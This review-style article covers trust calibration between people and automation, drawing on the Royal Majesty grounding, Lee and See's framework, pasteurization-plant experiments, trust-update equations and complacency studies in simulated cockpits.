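# Trust calibration in human-automation interaction, from industrial controllers to machines that converse

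## Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. Researchers in human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with technical systems, began studying it in the 1980s with industrial controllers, alarms and decision aids. Operators judged those machines mostly by whether they worked. Conversational systems, which people operate through ordinary written or spoken language, range from early chatbots to today's language models. Their users can also consider wording, tone, claims of confidence and stated reasons, which may or may not help them judge the machine.

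The problem arises because automation seldom removes the person. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. In the classic arrangement, the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions and must repeatedly decide whether to let the machine continue.

### A ship and a paper mill

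People sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that gave the field much of its vocabulary, cites a ship's crew who trusted a navigation system after it had failed, and paper mill operators who rejected controllers that could have helped them.

The cruise liner Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on the night of June 10, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the antenna cable of the satellite positioning (GPS) receiver came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current.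 It gave a series of chirps lasting one second in all, and from then on showed "SOL" and "DR" on a display three inches high. Nobody had connected an external alarm. The autopilot took its position from the receiver and was not programmed to detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and sea. The ship drifted west-southwest while the bridge displays showed it on course. Lee and See say this lasted 24 hours, but by the NTSB's times it was more than 30.

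The officers had several chances to catch the error. The ship carried a second radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed its true position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The second officer, who had the last watch, testified that it was not his practice to verify the GPS against it. Earlier that evening, the chief officer had taken a radar target for a buoy he expected at about that time and place, though the glare of the setting sun kept him from seeing it. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported high red lights to port and, later, blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. The master came to the bridge more than once and checked the chart and the radar map, but both took the ship's position from the same GPS receiver.

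The NTSB put the officers' overreliance on the automation first in its statement of probable cause. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the cues.

There is less evidence from the paper mills. Lee and See mention them in passing, citing field studies that Shoshana Zuboff published in 1988, and give no figures for what the refusals cost. They also repeat what one operator told Zuboff. He used to judge how a boiler was running by its sound and the colour of the fire, other men went by the smell, and he felt uncomfortable away from those signs. His unease was reasonable, because computerization had removed the evidence he could have used to tell whether the new arrangement was working.

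### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine do the work or following its advice.

Some earlier writers defined trust as an expectation about what another party will do. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party's actions, which is closer to an intention, and others equated it with being at risk. Lee and See sort these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. On the Royal Majesty, for example, an officer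 might believe that the GPS is accurate to within 100 metres or so (the belief), feel at ease depending on it (the attitude), and mean to plot his hourly positions from it and keep Loran-C in reserve (the intention). He might then do so and not act on a lookout's report (the behaviour).

It is useful to distinguish trust, intention and behaviour because one does not always lead to the next. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Heavy workload or doubts about one's own skill also change behaviour without any change in trust. People may also rely on something they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that an employee may cooperate with a colleague he does not trust at all, because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, an operator may rely on a controller he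 does not trust because he is under orders to leave it switched on.

So reliance alone is weak evidence of trust. Overreliance on automation aboard the Royal Majesty is well documented, but overtrust has to be inferred from it. The second officer's testimony supports that inference, although he had been standing watches alone for only three weeks and might have claimed to see a buoy out of embarrassment.

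In Lee and See's model, trust and reliance form a feedback loop, because what people do with a machine determines what they can learn about it. An operator who does not trust a controller tends not to use it, so they see little of what it can do and have no reason to trust it more. An operator who trusts it uses it, watches it less closely, and may keep trusting it despite occasional faults. Two people who start out almost alike can therefore diverge until one runs everything automatically and the other runs everything by hand. The strength of this feedback depends on the machine. Someone who looks at the targets an aid picks out can learn how good the aid is even if they ignore its choices, whereas someone running a pump by hand learns nothing about how the automatic controller would have run it.

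The model also covers trust that does not come from experience with the machine. Lee and See distinguish three processes by which people take in information. In the analytic process, people reason from evidence. In the analogical process, they rely on category, rule or reputation, as when they trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title. The affective process is emotional, and Lee and See hold that it influences reasoning more than the reverse. One experiment they cite shows that people may need little direct evidence to trust a machine. False alarms tend to make people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the slowing.

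### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two failures their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See add that in misuse, a person inadvertently violates a critical assumption on which the automation depends. For the Royal Majesty's GPS, the assumption was that the receiver had a satellite signal.

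False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, meaning how often the condition occurs. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of normal checks, and that a fault turns up once in 1,000 checks. Over 1,000 checks, the alarm will sound about once for a real fault and about ten times for nothing. An operator who starts ignoring it is responding to the fact that most of the alarms he hears are false, even though the device is very good by the usual engineering measures.

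Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for cases where designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so these are not always simply operators' mistakes. The NTSB's findings about training and bridge design fit this account well.

Misuse and disuse describe behaviour. The corresponding terms for attitudes are overtrust, where trust exceeds what the machine can do, and undertrust, where it falls short. Lee and See call the latter "distrust", but that suggests active suspicion, and a paper mill operator may simply have been unconvinced. Overtrust tends to produce misuse and undertrust disuse, though other factors also affect whether people act on their attitudes. For machines that give advice, it is also common to count individual cases of overreliance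 (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice).

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

On a plot of a person's trust against the machine's capability, well-calibrated trust falls on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and undertrust below. Lee and See add two further properties, because a person whose trust matches the machine's capability on average can still make bad decisions.

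Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in the machine's capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. Trust has high functional specificity when a person trusts each function or mode on its own merits, and low functional specificity when one level of trust covers the whole system. It has high temporal specificity when it follows the machine's capability from moment to moment, and low temporal specificity when it reflects only capability over the long run.

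A worked example shows why calibration alone is not enough. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 50% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80.

A user who expects the machine to be right 80% of the time on every task may be perfectly calibrated on average, and a researcher who compared her mean expectation with the machine's mean accuracy would then find nothing wrong. But her trust has no resolution, so she undertrusts the machine by 10 percentage points on the tasks it does well and overtrusts it by 30 points on the tasks it does badly. These errors cancel only because the tasks it does well are three times as common.

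How much this harms her results depends on her own skill at the work. Suppose she knows her own accuracy, which is the same on both kinds of task, and gives the machine every task she expects it to do better than she would.

- If she is right 70% of the time, she hands over everything, since 80 beats 70, and gets 80 tasks in 100 right. Had she known where the machine was weak, she would have kept those tasks for herself and got 85 right.
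- If she is right 85% of the time, she hands over nothing and gets 85 right. Had she known where the machine was strong, she would have given it those tasks and got 88.75 right.

The same flat expectation leads to misuse in one case and disuse in the other. The loss is greatest, at 7.5 tasks in 100, when her accuracy is close to 80%. If her accuracy is below 50% or above 90%, resolution makes no difference, because the machine is then either better or worse than her at every task.

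Resolution without calibration is also of little help. A user who expected 70% accuracy on the tasks the machine does well and 30% on the others, when the true figures were 90% and 50%, would have the difference right but undertrust the machine by 20 points on both. If her own accuracy were 75% on every task, she would never use the machine, even on the tasks where it is more accurate than she is.

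Even the well-informed user sometimes relies on the machine when it is wrong. If she is 70% accurate on her own, she delegates 75 tasks in 100, and the machine gets 7.5 of them wrong. Judged case by case, each of those errors counts as overreliance, but her policy is the best available to her. It can be right to rely on an imperfect machine, as Lee and See also observe, and a single bad outcome does not show that the person trusted it too much.

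In the example, the machine was weak at one kind of task, so the remedy was functional specificity, which means holding separate expectations for separate jobs. On the Royal Majesty, the problem was largely that the GPS's reliability changed over time. The GPS was working well when the navigator compared it with Loran-C shortly after departure, and the two positions agreed to within about a mile. The officers' trust was justified for that half hour but badly misplaced for the next day and a half. The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp and a few small letters. All the watch officers testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them.

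### What trust rests on

The officers would have learned from the letters how the receiver was working, which is a different kind of evidence from a record of good positions. Lee and See group the evidence for trust into three categories. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including its reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why someone built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Lee and See match these categories to the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues say make a person trustworthy.

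| Basis of trust in a machine | Counterpart between people | The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: what it does | Ability: skill within a particular domain | It agreed with Loran-C at the start of the voyage |
| Process: how it works | Integrity: holding to principles that the trusting person accepts | Without satellites it estimated position from speed and heading alone |
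| Purpose: what it was made for | Benevolence: wanting to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit | Raytheon designed it to stand alone; on this ship it fed an autopilot |

The last column shows that the bases can support different levels of trust. The receiver's record was good, but its process had changed within an hour of departure. Its purpose also fitted the bridge poorly, because the receiver dated from the mid- to late 1980s, when navigators commonly worked by dead reckoning and would have seen the fallback as a convenience. The autopilot's manufacturer told the NTSB that it had expected Loran-C to back up the GPS, and that nobody had mentioned dead reckoning. A good record is evidence of future performance only while the machine keeps working in the same way and on the same job, and you cannot learn from the record whether it does.

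People infer one basis of trust from another. They may take a steady record as a sign of a sound mechanism, or predict a machine's performance from its designer's stated aim. Lee and See expect trust with a single basis to be more fragile than trust with several. They also argue that the bases need not come in a fixed order. Between people, trust often starts from reliability and ends in something like faith, and Zuboff described operators moving from trial and error to understanding, and then to a leap of faith. But in experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, faith could come first when operators had read a description of the controller's purpose. New users may have a clear statement of a machine's purpose before they have any record to judge it by.

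The match with human qualities gets looser further down the table, and benevolence is the hardest to match. Ability and performance are close, and both are specific to a domain. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, coworkers trust someone with technical analysis but would not send that person to an important customer. Integrity and process match less closely, since an algorithm can suit a situation without holding to any principle.

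Mayer and colleagues explain benevolence with the example of a mentor. A junior employee may hesitate to confess a mistake to a highly able and entirely honest manager if he has no particular attachment to her, because he might put the company first. A well-meaning mentor could also damage her career if he does not know what to tell to whom. Predictability is not enough either, since employees will not bring bad news to a boss who always punishes them for it. It is a much better basis for trusting a pump controller, because there is no self-interest behind the controller's behavior. However, Mayer and colleagues confine their definition of trust to parties whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition, which on a strict reading excludes the controller.

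Lee and See note that the most central elements of trust between people are loyalty, benevolence and shared values, all of which presuppose intentions, which automation does not have. The relationship is also one-sided, since a person who is aware of being watched and judged may behave well to earn trust, but a controller does not. Lee and See argue that a machine still embodies its designers' intentions, so the concept of purpose applies to it, and an operator can learn about that purpose from documentation and training.

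They add that people may attribute intentions and motives to a machine as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human characteristics such as speech, a qualification that matters more now than it did in 2004. Experiments on social responses to computers had already given them reason to expect this. An operator of the pump controller was likely to consider only the designers' purpose. A user of a machine that talks may also infer a purpose from its manner, and that purpose need not be the designers' or have any bearing on how often the machine is right.

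## How operators learned to trust a machine from its record

Starting in the late 1980s, researchers studied how people learn from a machine's record by having them run a simulated milk pasteurization plant. The researchers could make the plant's pump fail in a chosen way, ask operators how much they trusted the pump, and track their answers from one run to the next.

### The pasteurization plant

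Jieun Lee (not the Lee of Lee and See) rebuilt the plant to repeat a well-known experiment and described it in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). The operator saw a diagram of vats and pipes. Raw milk ran into a main vat, and a pump sent it to a heater. A three-way valve then sorted the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85°C went to the output vat, hotter milk went to waste, and cooler milk returned to the main vat to be heated again. The operator had to pasteurize as much milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat, because the plant shut down if the vat ran dry.

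Operators always ran the heater by hand, setting the flow and temperature of the steam. For the pump, they could type in a target rate or switch to automatic mode, which matched the pump's rate to the incoming flow. An earlier version of the plant, which Lee and Moray used in 1992, had two pumps and a heater. Operators could set each of them to manual or automatic control, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021).

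Following the original design, Jieun Lee introduced faults in the pump and its display. The pump could respond exactly to a command, run 10% too fast every time, or miss the target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2%. The display could be accurate, read 10% too high, or vary at random. Combining these gave nine plants, and each operator ran every plant four times. Lee warned them that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective in some plants, but did not say which.

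After each run, operators rated the pump by marking lines 100 millimetres long, with "extremely high" at the right-hand end. One line was for overall trust in the pump, and others were for how predictable it was, whether the operator could count on it to do its job, and whether it would cope with other conditions in future. Each operator had already done at least eight training sessions by this stage.

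### Predictability, dependability and faith

In papers of 1987 and 1994, Muir proposed that trust in a machine grows the way trust between people does. The model came from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who argued in 1985 that people in close relationships first learn to predict what a partner will do, then come to see the partner as dependable, and finally develop faith, which covers situations the couple has never faced. For a machine, predictability is how consistently it acts in a given situation, and dependability is how far operators can rely on it as a whole. Faith is the expectation that it will perform in situations where its past behaviour provides no evidence.

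The sequence is appealing because each stage seems to depend on the one before. An operator can see within a few minutes whether a pump does the same thing twice. It takes longer to learn whether the pump is reliable in general, and longer still to have grounds to expect that it will handle untried conditions.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested the proposal on the pasteurization plant. At several points as the operators gained experience, they checked which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust. According to Jieun Lee's account, faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, and finally predictability, the reverse of the proposed order.

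Lee and See argue that the order depends on the information available, and that these operators had already read what the controller was for. This explanation is hard to test unless a researcher varies the information and predicts the order in advance.

The reversed order itself has not held up well. In an experiment published in 2021, Jieun Lee and colleagues recruited twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, excluded three who let the plant crash, and analysed the other nine. The table shows the share of variation in overall trust that each rating accounted for by itself.

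| Point in the experiment | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| First training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Fault-free plant in the main experiment | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability came first at every point. The students had started with a detailed manual, so one might have expected from Lee and See's account that faith would come first early on, as Muir and Moray had found.

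Still, nine people is a very small sample for separating three ratings that rise and fall together. At two of the four points, predictability and dependability were so closely correlated that Lee had to analyse them separately. "Can you count on the pump to do its job?" is also close to a paraphrase of "do you trust the pump?", so people may answer both similarly whatever their trust rests on.

The Tsukuba students also left the pump in automatic mode more often, 64% of the time compared with about 12% in the original experiment. Lee suggests that people had grown used to automation in the intervening decades, though the students may also have lacked confidence in their own manual control. The rebuilt plant was not an exact copy, because Lee had limited information about the original settings. Its pump started at 20 litres a second, while a picture of the old display showed 80.

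Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, ran two more experiments, the second with engineering students like those in the original. In both, dependability was the best predictor at first, and predictability and faith came later. This order contradicts both the one Muir proposed and the one she and Moray found. The research teams overlap, so these are not fully independent replications.

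One result from Jieun Lee's thesis does support the idea that information matters. In a further experiment with engineering students, dependability again predicted trust best at most points, but faith became the best predictor once the students felt they understood how all parts of the plant worked. On this evidence, operators' trust does not develop in a fixed order. The evidence best supports dependability as the first basis of trust, though the caveat about the wording of the question still applies.

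The replication's results also differed from the original's on what operators meant by trust. Muir and Moray found that trust rested mainly on perceived competence, which in this plant meant delivering the flow the operator asked for. In eight of Jieun Lee's nine plants, a rating called responsibility predicted trust better. It covered whether the pump did the job it was designed for and kept up the volume in the vat. Responsibility was the better predictor for the three students who had used only automatic mode, and competence was better for the three who had used only manual. This difference is plausible, because an operator who types in targets can see whether the pump hits them, while one who leaves it on automatic mostly sees whether the vat stays full. But groups of three are too small to do more than suggest it.

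### An equation for trust

Ratings at a few points in an experiment show where trust stands, but not how it got there. Lee and Moray (1992) asked how trust on one trial follows from trust, faults and output on the trial before. They called the result a trust transfer function. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give it with its coefficients, which multiply out to

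T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1).

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, t is the current trial and t−1 the one before. P is performance from 0 to 100. F is the size of the fault, coded by the pump's average departure from its setting: 0 for no fault, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 for departures of 15, 20, 30 and 35%. The general form in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) also has a random term for changes in trust that the other terms do not explain.

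- **0.570 T(t−1).** Operators carry over 57% of their previous trust, so one bad trial cannot wipe out a good record.
- **−0.740 F(t).** Each step up in the fault code costs about three quarters of a point at once.
- **+0.296 F(t−1).** A past fault seems to raise trust, which looks odd until you notice that the first term has already carried over 57% of the damage, or 0.422 points per step. This term gives back 0.296, leaving 0.126. About five sixths of a fault's direct effect has therefore gone by the next trial.
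- **+0.062 P(t).** Ten more points of performance add about 0.6 to trust.
- **−0.013 P(t−1).** This is a similar but weaker correction. It leaves about 36% of the effect of good or bad performance in place on the next trial.

The equation has separate terms for faults and performance, so a fault lowers trust even if output does not drop. Performance is that of the whole system, including the operator, so the record that operators learn from partly reflects their own actions. An operator who sets the steam badly gets a poor result, and in the equation this lowers their trust in the automation just as a poor result caused by the pump would.

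The equation goes back only one trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. Older trials can still affect an operator's trust, because each trial's trust already contains a fading share of all the trials before it.

An example shows how a passing fault differs from one that stays. Suppose performance has been steady at 80 with no faults, for which the equation gives a trust of 9.1. Then a fault of the largest size occurs, and performance drops to 40 for one trial. Performance returns to 80 on the next trial, either because the fault has gone or because the operator has worked around it.

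| | Before | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on trial 1 only | 9.1 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Fault on every trial | 9.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The second row resembles what Lee and Moray saw. According to Jieun Lee's summary of their results, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even though the fault continued. In the example, the recovery comes entirely from improved performance.

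The coefficients describe one group of people running one simulation, and they do not generalize well. If performance stayed above 88 without faults, the equation would eventually predict trust above the top of the ten-point scale. The fault codes are also unevenly spaced, so one step can mean 5 percentage points or 10. This caused difficulty for Raeth and Reising when they adapted the equation for combat pilots and needed a code for complete failure. They assigned code 5 to a fault of 100%, although John Lee, who had collected the original data, recommended 45%. They acknowledged that no experimental data supported their choice.

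### A simpler version

The basic behaviour is easier to see in a first-order update, in which trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest performance:

new trust = old trust + k × (performance − old trust).

Suppose, for illustration, that trust and performance share a scale from 0 to 100, trust stands at 80, and the learning rate k is 0.3. On one bad trial, the machine performs at 40, and trust falls to 80 + 0.3 × (40 − 80) = 68. If performance then returns to 80, trust climbs to 71.6, 74.1 and 75.9 over the next three trials. Each good trial closes 30% of the remaining gap, so trust takes seven good trials to come within a point of where it began, even though the learning rate is the same for good and bad trials.

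Failures seem to move trust much more than successes do, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* concludes from earlier experiments. If k stays at 0.3 for bad trials but is only 0.1 for good ones, the same recovery takes 24 trials instead of seven. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that can reproduce this imbalance by switching between sets of linear coefficients, with separate sets for each supervisor.

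No learning rate is right for every machine. With k at 0.3, an operator loses 12 points of trust after a single bad trial that was only a fluke. With k at 0.1 she loses only 4, but if the machine's performance has permanently dropped from 80 to 40, her trust takes 14 trials to come within 10 points of the new level, compared with four at the higher rate. A low rate therefore suits a steady machine with occasional brief faults, while a high rate suits one whose reliability changes abruptly, as the GPS receiver's did on the Royal Majesty. No learning rate would have helped that ship's officers, however, because they had not noticed any sign of the change.

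### What made trust rise and fall

In both equations, a fault matters according to its size or its cost, but Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Judged by output alone, those operators trusted the pump too little. Such a fault can still be informative, though, since a pump that misses its target harmlessly today may miss it tomorrow when the vat is nearly empty.

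The kind of error also mattered. Jieun Lee reports that in Muir and Moray's experiments, trust tended to grow with experience when the pump worked properly or made a constant error, but not when the error varied. An operator can correct for a constant error. If the pump always runs 10% too fast, asking for 18.2 litres a second produces 20. A random error with a standard deviation of 2% is much smaller, typically under half a litre a second at that rate, but the operator can't correct for it in advance. An operator who wants control therefore has reason to distrust the variable pump more, although it would deserve more trust than the constant one if only the average size of the error mattered.

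The replication supports only part of this. A randomly varying display lowered overall trust to 75, from 83 with an accurate one. Errors in the pump's response made no significant difference to overall trust, and trust rose from about 77 to 80 over the four runs with the randomly varying pump. Students scored lower with the constant error than with the varying one, averaging 91 against 95, which suggests that many never worked out how to correct for it. A constant error is easier to handle only if people recognize it as constant. Nine of the original twelve said they had noticed errors, but they could not say how faults in the pump differed from faults in the display.

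When Muir and Moray's operators came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted its other functions less, but their distrust did not spread to a separate component in the same plant or to other systems. Their trust therefore had some functional specificity, at the level of the component. Whether it was specific enough depends on whether the component's functions share parts. Two functions of a pump may share a motor or a sensor, so that a fault in one is evidence about the other. If they share nothing, an operator who distrusts both is giving up a function that works.

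The effect of when errors occur is harder to assess. Jieun Lee cites a 2012 study by Manzey and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's trust in an aid and their use of it. Later improvement may not restore that trust. *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, a post on a Dalhousie University blog, describes an experiment in which trust did not recover as the automation improved. The researchers had not given people direct feedback on its performance, so anyone who wasn't checking for themselves could not know it had improved.

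Lee and See cite estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% for the level of reliability below which trust collapses, a range too wide to be much use as a design rule. There is little reason to expect a single figure, since a failure that an operator can easily catch does less harm than one that empties the vat. Reliability is also hard to judge from a short record. A machine that is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of making two errors or fewer in 20 trials, and two errors is what you would expect from a machine that is right 90% of the time. Two operators could therefore use the same machine for an afternoon and reasonably come away with different levels of trust.

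### Trust as a running estimate of probability

Lee and Moray's equation gives trust as a single number and doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Guo and Yang (2021) proposed a model that also represents the amount of evidence, by treating trust at any moment as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values between 0 and 1. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that the model predicted people's trust more accurately than existing models.

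A Beta distribution has two parameters, which can be read as tallies of successes, a, and failures, b. Its mean is a/(a + b). In a simple version of the model, each success adds to a and each failure adds to b, and the two can carry different weights. Suppose one operator has tallies of 8 and 2 and another has 80 and 20. Both have a mean trust of 0.80, so a single questionnaire cannot tell them apart. After one failure with a weight of 1, the first operator's trust falls to 8/11, or 0.73, while the second's falls only to 80/101, or 0.79. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* makes the general point that two people can have the same trust at a given moment but change it differently afterwards.

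The weights account for failures affecting trust more than successes do. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, the first operator's trust drops to 8/13, or 0.62, and she needs twelve successes to bring it back to 0.80, compared with four if the weights were equal.

The two kinds of model also differ in how a long record affects trust. In the first-order update, a failure lowers trust by the same amount on the thousandth trial as on the tenth, if trust was at the same level beforehand. In the Beta model, a failure lowers trust less as the record grows, which is appropriate only if the machine's reliability stays the same. After a thousand good trials, an operator who updated her trust this way would be slow to notice that the machine now fails half the time. Both kinds of model also update a single trust value for the whole machine, which suits a pump with one job better than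 a language model whose ability varies from task to task.

Neither model readily explains why early failures do lasting harm to trust. First-order updating gives the most weight to recent trials, so the effect of an early failure fades. With fixed weights, the simple Beta model gives the same level of trust whatever the order of successes and failures. Both models, however, assume that the operator keeps observing the machine's performance. In the plant, an operator who switches the pump to manual after an early failure sees no further successes or failures, so her trust stays at the level it reached after that failure.

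## From trust to reliance and monitoring

Two operators can trust a pump equally and still run it differently, because they may differ in how well they think they could run it by hand. If both rate the pump at 7 out of 10, an operator who rates her own manual control at 9 has a reason to take over, while a colleague who rates his at 5 has a reason to leave the pump on automatic.

### Trust and self-confidence

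John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested this idea on the pasteurization plant. The work was his dissertation, and he and Neville Moray published a paper under the same title in 1994. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and Lee compared the ratings with how they divided the work. In general form, the model makes the use of automation depend on trust minus self-confidence:

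A(t) = φ A(t−1) + β [T(t) − S(t)] + b + e(t)

A is the share of time the operator leaves a controller on automatic, T is trust and S is self-confidence. The term φ A(t−1) represents inertia, the tendency of people to keep doing what they did on the last trial. b is a personal bias towards or away from automation, and e is whatever the other terms don't explain. Unlike the trust transfer function, which predicts trust, this equation takes trust as given and predicts behaviour.

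Suppose, for illustration, that φ is 0.6, β is 5 and b is 20, with A in per cent. An operator whose trust equals her self-confidence settles at 50% automatic. With trust at 7, the colleague who rates himself at 5 settles at 75%, and an operator who rates herself at 9 settles at 25%. If the colleague's trust then falls to 3, his use of the pump's automatic control drops to 55% on the next trial, then to 43% and 36%, and eventually settles at 25%. Until it settles, he relies on the automation more than his new level of trust predicts, so a researcher who inferred his trust from his behaviour would overestimate it.

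Lee's model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. It also described operators' behaviour in a further experiment with different faults, where the personal biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation. Trust and self-confidence account for only part of these high figures, because the model also includes a personal bias term, which absorbs stable differences between people, and an inertia term, which predicts well whenever people leave a setting alone.

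People can also misjudge their own ability. Suppose a machine is right 80% of the time and its user knows this, but she thinks she is right 85% of the time when she is actually right 75% of the time. Her trust in the machine is perfectly calibrated, yet she does all the work herself and gets five more tasks in 100 wrong than the machine would have. Lee and See cite a similar case, a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens. Participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that the researchers had modelled on the participants' own behaviour and that performed exactly as well as they did.

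Self-confidence varies with the setting too. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one, who knew less that they could use instead. According to Lee and See, drivers who doubted both automated hazard signs and themselves had a heavier workload, which seems natural if they kept worrying whichever they relied on.

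Whether people think they are relying on a machine or a person also seems to matter. Lee and See describe a 2000 experiment in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let operators delegate control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they thought was another operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to delegation when operators knew they were dealing with automation. With the supposed colleague, operators delegated more when they thought others saw them as less trustworthy. One possible reason is that operators felt wholly responsible for what the automation did but felt they shared responsibility with a person.

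### What an operator sees after choosing

An operator who switches to manual no longer sees how the pump performs under automatic control, so a small difference in self-confidence can have lasting effects. We can see this by adding a decision rule to the first-order update from the previous section.

Suppose two operators each run the pump on automatic only while their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, which is 65 for the first operator and 70 for the second. As in the earlier example, one bad trial lowers their trust from 80 to 68. The first operator keeps the pump on automatic, and his trust recovers as it did in that example. The second switches to manual, so her trust stays at 68 indefinitely.

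One trial run would bring her back to using the automation, since seeing the pump perform at 80 would raise her trust to 71.6. Lee and See note that operators sometimes knowingly give up some performance to learn how the automation behaves. But she has little reason to do this if she thinks she already knows.

People who trust automation highly can also miss evidence about how well it works. In the last of Lee's experiments, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. The colleague who keeps using the pump can see its record, but he may check less of it as his trust grows.

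### Watching a machine that usually works

Researchers call this kind of inattention complacency and have studied it mainly in simulated cockpits. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three tasks at once on a computer. The participants used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, managed the fuel in an aircraft's tanks by switching pumps on and off, and watched four gauges for temperature and pressure. Automation did the gauge-watching for them most of the time.

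Sixteen times in each 10-minute block, the pointer on one of the gauges drifted out of its normal range. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the fault and press a key. If the participant also missed it, the fault corrected itself after 10 seconds.

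For half the participants, the automation's reliability was constant. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, reliability alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. The researchers expected constant reliability to encourage complacency. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who encounter a device that behaves the same way each time form a fixed view of it early and stop reconsidering it.

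The results fit the prediction. In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the automation's missed faults they caught, but they did in all eleven blocks that followed. After the fourth block, people with variable automation caught more than 80% of these faults, while the rate for those with constant automation stayed low. The experimenters turned the automation off for the last two blocks, leaving all 16 faults to the participants. The constant group then improved but still did not match the variable group.

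Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments. When people had other tasks to do while monitoring the automation, they caught fewer of its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied, a difference that emerged after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently in both conditions, so a reliable machine does not by itself make people poor monitors.

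Lee and See report that later experiments gave the same result with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, which answers the objections that the earlier participants were novices and that the machine was implausibly unreliable. In their literature review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

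The cost to the whole system depends on both the machine and the person. If automation catches a fraction r of faults and its operator catches a fraction d of the rest, together they catch

r + (1 − r)d.

An operator who catches 30% of what an 87.5% reliable machine misses brings the combined detection rate to 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.30, or 91.25%. An operator who catches 80% of what a 56.25% reliable machine misses brings it to the same total. A much more reliable machine can therefore bring no improvement if its user watches less closely, though the operators' figures are illustrative.

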